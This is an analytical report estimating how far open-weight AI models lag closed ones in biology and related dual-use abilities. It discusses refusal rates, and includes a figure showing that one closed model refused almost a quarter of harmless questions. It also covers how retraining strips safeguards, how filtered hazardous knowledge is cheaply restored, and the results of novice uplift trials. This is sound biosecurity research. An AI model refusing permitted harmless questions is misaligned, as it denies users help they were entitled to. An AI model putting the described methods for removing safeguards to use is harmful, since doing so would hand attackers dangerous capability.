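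On another general biology test, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard* lists Kimi K3 at 72.6%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 75.6%. The best closed model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 81.1%. These scores are harder to convert into a lag in months. Several closed models of different ages are within two points of one another near the top, so a small change in Kimi's score would change the lag a lot.

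These are the lags that the comparisons imply, none of which the evaluators calculated themselves.

| Comparison | Implied lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5's dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3 above GPT-5.5 on molecular biology | 3 months at most |
| GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on Fragment Design | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 close to Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's tests | Almost 6 months |
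| Kimi K3 below GPT-5.2 on World-Class Biology | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 below Claude Sonnet 4 on Fragment Design | More than 8 months |

We give somewhat more weight to the World-Class Biology figure than to the shorter ones. Strong models still get half of its questions wrong, and it distinguishes between those models better than the molecular biology test does. We therefore guess that the lag is six months, slightly above the middle of the table's figures, but we could be wrong by three or four months in either direction.

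### SecureBio's figure of four months

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models ahead of open-weight ones by "around 4 months", but gives no source for the number. The paper introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. It mentions the number while discussing biological safeguards, so readers could easily conclude that SecureBio measured the lag in biology.

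SecureBio's four-month figure probably comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, which is for general ability, not biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the same test, cites that estimate when it says open-weight models still trail in capability. The lag in biology may also be four months, but SecureBio's statement isn't separate evidence for it.

Government evaluators haven't filled the gap. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they looked only at hacking.

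SecureBio has most of what it would need to measure a lag. Its public dashboard shows scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested in the same way. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the biology tests into one score using Epoch AI's method for its general index. SecureBio's announcement of the index includes no scores for open-weight models and no estimate of the lag.

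Anyone with the index scores could compare open-weight and closed models by date, as Epoch does, but they would first have to decide how to treat refusals. Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers the scores of the most cautious closed models, which makes the lag in ability look shorter than it is. Leaving out refused questions can also skew the comparison, because the questions a model still answers may be easier or harder than the rest.

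### Ceiling effects

A test stops measuring the lag well when the best models score close to its maximum. The formula behind these indexes shows why. Suppose one model is one unit more able than another. On a test where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 73%, and the difference is obvious. On an easier test where the weaker model scores 98%, the stronger one scores 99%. An evaluator would conclude that the lag has disappeared, although the difference in ability is the same.

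Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models had quickly come close to perfect scores on most of the older public biology tests, with the VCT as the main exception.

It is unclear how much higher than 54% models can score on the VCT. The highest achievable score may be well below 100% if some answer keys contain mistakes or depend on a laboratory's habits. Gains in the best score slowed from about two points a month between o1 and o3 to about 0.7 points a month in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5. Models may be nearing the maximum, or the remaining questions may be harder.

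Slow progress makes any estimate of the lag imprecise, even without a ceiling on scores. When scores rise by 0.7 points a month, an error of one point in a model's score changes its estimated lag by about a month and a half. The standard error on the VCT's 107 text questions is almost five points, or about seven months of progress. The human pathogens test has a similar problem because the five best open-weight models score within one point of one another.

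A lag protects people only until open-weight models become capable enough to be dangerous. If that takes roughly an expert's skill at troubleshooting, open-weight models reached that level in 2025, and the fact that they still trail GPT-5.5 by months provides no protection against that ability. The remaining lag could still matter a great deal if the dangerous level is far above anything these tests measure.

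We can't tell from the tests which is true. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. Ho and Berg observe that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because making a weapon involves much more than answering questions. Open-weight models no longer score low enough to be reassuring.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons, and specialist biology models

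Evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on nuclear weapons. Reflection ran its 13 models on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to chemical weapons. GLM-5.3 scored highest with 78%, Kimi K3 scored 77%, and the lowest score was 59%. Guessing would give 25%. Reflection took the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason first. Developers of closed models usually don't share these probabilities, so the scores can't be used to calculate a lag. The test also has little to do with practical work. Ho and Berg compare its questions to a science quiz and considered the test largely saturated by mid-2025. SecureBio plans to extend its refusal test to chemical, radiological and nuclear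 topics, but that would measure whether models refuse to help, not their knowledge.

Specialist biology models, which work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language, often have no lag because many are public from the start. RFdiffusion3, which designs new proteins, came out as open-source software in December 2025, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that about 58% of the models it surveyed share the code needed to run them, though fewer share their weights. Only 1.4% of the specialist models have any documented safeguards, compared with 95% of leading language models. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a protein model, made it noticeably worse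 at tasks involving viruses. Using specialist models takes expertise, so the lag between open and closed language models still matters. A language model that can choose the right tool, run it and interpret the results would let less skilled people use it. RAND, a policy research organisation, and SecureBio have begun to test language models on this, with SecureBio using nine tasks drawn from a protein design project. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on SecureBio's tasks when it attempted them, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

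## Does the lag shrink when safeguards are removed or a model is retrained?

Removing an open-weight model's refusals barely changes what it can do, so the lag in ability stays about the same. But the lag in the help an attacker can get may fall to zero, because the best closed models refuse many dangerous requests. Retraining can also add some ability. Developers can lengthen the lag in a subject by leaving dangerous material about it out of a model's training data, but only until someone trains the model on that material.

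### A six-month lag in ability and no lag in help

Most published estimates of the lag compare models' abilities, but an attacker gets an answer only if the model does not refuse the request and its provider does not block the output.

Suppose an attacker has 100 dangerous questions and closed models refuse 95 of them. The attacker uses copies of open-weight models that no longer refuse anything.

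| Model | Answers it knows | Share refused | Correct answers the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, January | 60 | 95% | 3 |
| Best open-weight model, January | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Best closed model, July | 80 | 95% | 4 |
| Best open-weight model, July | 60 | 0% | 60 |

The closed model from January answers five questions, 60% of them correctly, so it gives the attacker three correct answers. The weaker open-weight model gives the attacker 40. The figure for the closed model assumes that it is no more likely to refuse questions it would get right than questions it would get wrong.

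A closed model became capable of 60 correct answers in January and an open-weight model in July, so the lag in ability is six months. The lag in obtainable help is the time between when an attacker could first get 60 correct answers from any model and when an attacker could get them from an open-weight model. Both happened in July, so this lag is zero.

The lag in obtainable help is zero here because the closed model's safeguards kept the help from the attacker for six months. If someone had bypassed the safeguards in March, the lag would have been four months, and the attacker would have had the help four months sooner. Defenders therefore need to know when dangerous help first becomes available from any source, and they can't learn that from a short lag.

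### How often models refuse dangerous biology questions

SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, shows how far real models are from this example. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Of these, 398 are requests for information that models should withhold from the general public, such as how to obtain live samples of dangerous pathogens. The other 144 are harmless questions, included to catch models that refuse too much. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models, and a panel of three language models judged whether each response contained the requested information.

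The share of dangerous prompts refused varied by more than 90 percentage points. Where Marshall and colleagues tested a closed model twice, the table below gives the later result, from July 2026.

| Model | Type | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% |
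| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused more often than any other open-weight model, but still less than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious enough that it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless questions, mostly those close to dangerous topics.

An attacker can choose the most permissive model. DeepSeek V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in BioTIER, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download. BioTIER does not test whether the models are capable enough, because it records whether an answer is substantive and not whether it is correct. The 379 is therefore an upper limit on the number of useful answers DeepSeek V3.1 gave.

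The real lag in obtainable help is probably not quite zero, because closed models answer some dangerous questions too. In July, four leading closed models together answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts, although Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to what the other three gave. Almost no model guarded one topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous. Even the four Claude models with the highest refusal rates answered up to 83% of the prompts on it, so attackers can already use most of the closed models' extra ability on that topic. BioTIER also didn't test attempts to trick models into answering, so it understates what a persistent attacker could get from a closed model. On the other hand, it doesn't account for the chance that a provider notices the questions and closes the account.

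The lag in obtainable help can change within weeks, even if no new model comes out, because providers can change how much help a closed model gives at any time. Between the two test dates, which were weeks apart, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, as Google began to block requests outside the model. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

### Why refusal tests give a lower bound

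CAISI also compared refusals in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, testing American closed models with their public safeguards in place. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. As with BioTIER, CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

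CAISI calls these results a lower bound on misuse because it measured only what people can get by prompting and tested no copies with the refusals removed. GLM-5.2's 33% refusal rate on BioTIER therefore describes what a casual user would meet, while a determined attacker might meet almost no refusals.

The same point applies to CAISI's ability tests, which left every model's trained refusals in place. If an open-weight model refuses some tasks, its score falls below what an attacker could achieve with an altered copy, and the lag looks longer than it is. This probably matters little for hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks CAISI checked, but it could matter more in biology.

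### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Retraining could do more than remove refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

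Training the model to comply brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. The released model scored zero on long written questions about biological threats because it refused them all, but after retraining it scored above the human expert baseline.

OpenAI then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and compared it with a non-refusing version of o3, one of its best closed models. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, including the VCT, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had released o3 in April, so SecureBio's results imply that the retrained open-weight model lagged by a little under four months.

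Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge and came from problems such as poor time management or giving up too early on approaches that were working. Every version scored below o3 or level with it. On simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless they got hints.

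OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) supports the release with two findings. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model also came close to the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained those other models, which may therefore be capable of more than the tests showed, and this strengthens the argument that gpt-oss added little.

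The study may have underestimated what a retrained gpt-oss could do. It used a small set of training data that covered only some of the relevant skills, and the models had fairly basic tools. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and didn't test the effect of putting it back.

An outside review by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some reassurance about the study's method but less about its conclusion. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six most urgent. But OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" in biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them. METR also points out that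 the study left out attackers who benefit from someone else's work. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result.

### What stronger open-weight models have changed

OpenAI's conclusion applied to one model in August 2025. GLM-5.2, released ten months later, roughly matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. OpenAI had been treating some of its models as "High" in biology since at least ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. If GLM-5.2's ability in biology has roughly kept up with its general ability, it would probably reach the "High" threshold that gpt-oss stayed below, perhaps without any retraining beyond the removal of refusals.

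The hacking result also looks out of date. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's large gains in exploit building came from further training alone. Z.ai is an expert developer, but Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's best training methods, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. A more likely one is that newer models are good enough at long tasks in general to benefit from specialised training. If so, a well-funded attacker could now shorten the lag in hacking by more than OpenAI's study suggests.

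Wallace and colleagues recognised a weakness in their comparison with existing open-weight models. Each new model may add little to the danger from what people can already download, but a series of such releases can add up to a large increase. Reflection made a similar comparison to justify releasing Beam in November 2026, when the existing models were far stronger than those of 2025. To avoid this problem, a developer has to judge the absolute level of danger as well as the increase.

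### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals hide knowledge that a model still has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on this, which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passed some of those documents to a small language model, which chose the ones to keep.

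The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a threat-related biology test, but their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. Filtering can therefore leave a model far behind in one subject while it keeps up in others.

This effect may grow as models get larger. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialist biology models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The filtered models gained as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones did on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval of 13 to 60%).

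Milder cuts to training data have much less effect than deeper ones. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets and also filtered for hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction. After both models had been trained not to refuse, their biology scores were about the same. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but most of the new hacking ability remained.

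Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That is true of simple facts, but less true when someone needs help combining many sources or applying them to a failed experiment. Filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find online, which is also what the VCT and World-Class Biology try to test.

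### How well filtering survives retraining

An attacker with the weights can try to teach the model what the developer left out of its training data. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that this isn't much in absolute terms, since someone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands.

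Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. In their experiment, retraining restored nearly all the lost performance on viral proteins for about $80, even in the largest model.

Data may be a bigger obstacle to retraining than computing power. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the dataset used for retraining came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. That dataset was fairly harmless, and collecting dangerous material would take more expertise. Nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need, and a state programme might already have it.

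Several newer methods are meant to make removed knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and phrases on a topic from the training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this took 13 times as much retraining data as undoing a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training, while undoing whole-document filtering took only one and a half times as much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer can delete before release, and found the deletion about as hard to undo as strict filtering. The developer could also keep the complete version for trusted users.

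*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the strongest result, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical texts and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such texts. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model back to the level of an unfiltered one then took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

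Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model, or roughly 15 to 20 novels, and far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. But the two figures measure different things. *DETER* counted the text needed for the model to predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model does, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested specific knowledge. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. Even after much longer retraining, the *DETER* model still did worse on medical exam questions than the model with filtering alone.

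All these experiments used small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing knowledge from related material. The effects tended to be stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest models tested had a few billion parameters at most.

Filtering also lengthens the lag only if developers adopt it widely. The lag in biology depends on the best open-weight model in that field, so one developer's filter achieves little if a rival releases an equally capable model without one. If anyone with the right data retrains a filtered model to restore the missing knowledge and publishes the result, others can download that model without retraining it themselves.

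## How large is the lag for abilities that would help a mass-casualty attacker?

Nobody appears to have measured this lag. Doing so would take a trial comparing people who work with open-weight models, with closed models and with neither. The best substitute is to count from mid-2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help someone make a weapon. Open-weight models matched the general ability of those companies' models two to nine months later, and may have matched their biology scores within four months. It is much less clear how far this ability would take an attacker towards a working weapon.

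### Novices on written and computer-based tasks

A high test score indicates danger only if people achieve more with the model than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices had no science background and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only ordinary internet search. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, either with or without models.

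| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | No figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

Across all tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger here than the ratio of accuracies. Adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

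Models made no measurable difference on Long-Form Virology, a design task. All participants, including those without models, received the main scientific paper on the method at the start. If this explains the result, models helped on other tasks mainly by finding and combining information, and they would be less useful to an attacker who already knows the literature. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

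Models working alone usually scored higher than novices who used them. On routine molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, experts scored 33%, and novices using models scored 25%. A model's score therefore often overestimates what a novice will achieve with it.

The available models included the closed models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. About 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so novices could already get much of this help from closed models in 2025.

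### Novices in a laboratory

The study shows that models help people answer test questions, but not that people who can answer them can also do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether models help novices do that work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All the models were closed, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

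Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They were told what to produce but not how. Three of the five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
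| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without models and four with them. Because so few succeeded, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

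The partial results are more informative. Participants with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, access to AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. AI access seems likely to give a modest benefit, but not one as large as on written tasks.

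The two studies took place at about the same time and used several of the same models, so their results probably differ because the tasks were different. In the laboratory, participants could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For joining DNA, however, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

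The models may have been able to help participants more than they did. Participants could use Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 96% on SecureBio's DNA design task when it worked as an agent with software tools. That task differs from the one in the trial, but the contrast suggests that novices typing questions into a chat window did not get the model's best performance. Agents that run tools and check their own results are now far more common, so a repeat of the trial today might find a larger effect.

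On the other hand, Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project.

### Developers' own trials

Most earlier trials tested plans on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight improvement over internet access, and the improvement was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a model.

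Claude 3.7 and the Claude 4 models gave more help in Anthropic's tests of novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon. These results are hard for outsiders to interpret, partly because Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme or the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic measured help as a multiple of the 25% scored by people using only the internet, and mentioned a fivefold increase as a danger threshold, which would mean a score of 125%. Trials of this kind have also been small, often with eight to ten people.

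At least two developers have tested open-weight models in trials with human participants. Meta ran a text-based trial of Llama 3, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. Reflection's trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, is more relevant because it used Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, as well as Reflection's own Beam.

Reflection recruited 20 people without science degrees and gave ten Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. Each person had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the assigned model. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

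Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion. No group had internet access without a model, so the trial couldn't measure what either model added. The best scores also matter more than the typical one, because an attacker may be unusually capable or persistent. If one user in a sample of ten makes substantial progress, the true share of users who would do so could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

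Refusals may explain part of the difference between the models. Beam refused 65% of the dangerous prompts in SecureBio's refusal test, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. An attacker could remove the refusals from both, so the trial may understate how much either model would help in a real attempt.

None of these trials provides an estimate of the lag. The two largest used mainly or only closed models, and the one that used current open-weight models did not include a closed model for comparison.

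### The level at which developers tightened safeguards

Without a trial, we can instead measure the lag from when closed models may have reached a fixed level of ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but it acted because, as Ho and Berg quote it, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology.

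Neither company tied its decision to a score that outsiders could apply to other models. The closest common measure is Epoch AI's general index, the ECI. ChatGPT agent has no score in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, so the comparison must use an OpenAI model from around the same time instead. The table below lists the first scored open-weight model to pass each candidate.

| Closed model | Released | ECI | First open-weight model to score higher | Time taken |
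|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 143.4 | Qwen3-235B (145.8), July 25, 2025 | 2.1 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), January 27, 2026 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | 148.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), January 27, 2026 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6), April 20, 2026 | 8.4 months |

The choice of Opus 4 or o3 as the closed model for comparison changes the estimated lag from two months to nine, although the companies released the two models only five weeks apart.

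Part of the reason is that Opus 4 was not the best closed model in general ability when it came out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 145.1 in March 2025. If we count from the first closed model to reach Opus 4's level, which is the usual way to measure lag, open-weight models took four months. The two-month figure still measures how long Anthropic's new safeguards had been in place when a model of similar general ability became freely available.

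Open-weight models also improved slowly in the second half of 2025. The best scored 145.8 in July, 146.5 in December and 148.2 in late January. When progress is this slow, a small difference in score changes the lag by many months. Qwen3-235B scored only 1.5 points below o3 in July. If it had closed that gap, the lag behind o3 would have been 3.3 months instead of 9.4.

Errors of 1.5 points are well within the uncertainty. Epoch's interval for Opus 4 runs from 140.4 to 150.4, and its interval for Qwen3-235B runs from 142.3 to 153.0. DeepSeek's updated R1, released six days after Opus 4, scored 142.2, about a point below Opus 4. Under the generous rule Epoch uses for its headline estimate, R1 might count as having caught up with Opus 4 within a week.

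### What biology scores add

Anthropic and OpenAI based their decisions on biology, where models can rank differently than they do in general ability. For instance, Opus 4 has a lower ECI than o3, but only Opus 4 prompted its developer to act, either because Opus 4 was relatively strong in biology or because Anthropic was more cautious.

Open-weight models probably trailed o3 in biology by less than nine months. The released gpt-oss-120b has an ECI of 140.8, more than six points below o3, but a copy that OpenAI retrained matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests less than four months after o3 came out. An attacker who is worse at retraining than OpenAI would have had to wait longer to match o3.

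The closed models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone in 2025 averaged 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison scored at least 48%, including the oldest, gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. The comparison is rough because Reflection used a newer version of the test, and the 41% average could hide one closed model that did much better than the rest. Still, the scores suggest that gpt-oss-120b knew about as much as the closed models that had raised novices above expert level.

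These two comparisons suggest a biology lag of two and a half to four months at the mid-2025 level. That is shorter than our guess of six months for biology in general, but it reflects only one moment, and the open-weight models benefited from later testing and retraining. A good measurement would require running Opus 4, o3, ChatGPT agent and the open-weight models of 2025 on the same biology tests, with refusals removed from all. SecureBio has suitable tests.

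Open-weight models have almost certainly passed Opus 4. Kimi K2.6 scored eight points above it in April 2026, and stronger open-weight models have followed. The exact date they passed it matters less now than it did in 2025, but people still disagree about what passing it implies.

### The case that open-weight models are already too dangerous

One view is that open-weight models have passed the capability level that Anthropic and OpenAI considered serious enough to require filters and monitoring on their own models. Anyone can now run a more capable model without either safeguard. On this view, if the risk was too uncertain to accept without safeguards when a company could monitor its users and withdraw the model, it is hard to justify accepting it when nobody can do either.

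The best evidence for this view comes from written tasks. Models from mid-2025 helped people without scientific training beat expert virologists on questions in the experts' own fields, and freely available models now score higher than those models did.

The weakness of this comparison is that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, but never found that it was. An open-weight model that matches Opus 4 has therefore reached the level at which one company became unsure whether its model was dangerous. The level at which a model would change the outcome of an attack could be well above that.

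### The case that the threshold was only precautionary

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that the companies acted early, because it comes close to directly testing the models behind their 2025 decisions. Active Site gave novices Opus 4, o3 and other leading models, with the filters off, for eight weeks, and found no significant increase in the number who completed the core tasks. If people with those models and a free laboratory mostly failed to produce a harmless virus, an open-weight model that matches Opus 4 may give an attacker very little help.

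The trial was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate. It also tested people with almost no laboratory experience, while Anthropic's definition refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, who could ask better questions and spot more of a model's mistakes. Chan and colleagues expect users with some university training in biology to gain more than complete novices for this reason. No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without a model in a laboratory.

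The precaution was also reasonable given what Anthropic knew. Ho and Berg reviewed the evidence from eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that it didn't strongly support the claim that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to activate its protections, because the evidence didn't rule the claim out.

The trial's result is also limited to mid-2025 models. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so we can't conclude from the trial that they are harmless.

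### The case that skills and materials are the real barrier

A third view is that practical barriers, rather than a lack of knowledge, have always held most attackers back. Much laboratory skill is somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't easily put into words. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and has to keep testing the product in the real world. Written tests and planning trials cover little of this. If these are the main barriers, open-weight models' lag behind closed models hardly matters, because neither kind of model removes them.

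Active Site's trial supports this view for lone novices, because more than 90% of participants in each group failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory and weeks of practice.

But the trial also counts against the strongest version of that argument. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. They found joining DNA much harder, although it depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which better models could help with. Ho and Berg add that virologists do not usually rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

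A later analysis, which Chan and colleagues summarise, argues that the laboratory trial understates the risk because tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think. It reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from commercial suppliers. Accurate guidance does not show that a novice would succeed, and Chan and colleagues conclude that physical work remains a substantial barrier, though they also describe how software is starting to lower it. Junior researchers have successfully edited genes with help from a system built on a language model, and another system has used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. An attacker would need access to such equipment, so for now this mostly helps people inside well-funded laboratories.

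We find the argument about physical barriers convincing for an untrained person working alone, but much less convincing for someone who already has training and a laboratory, so the relevant lag is different for each.

| Possible attacker | Main obstacle | What we can say about the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained person working alone | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials | No meaningful estimate, because no trial has shown that even closed models get such a person through the work |
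| Trained biologist with laboratory access | Specialist knowledge outside their own field, troubleshooting | Probably close to the lag on biology tests, about six months, give or take three or four |
| Organised group | Combining skills, people and equipment | Similar to the lag for its most skilled members |
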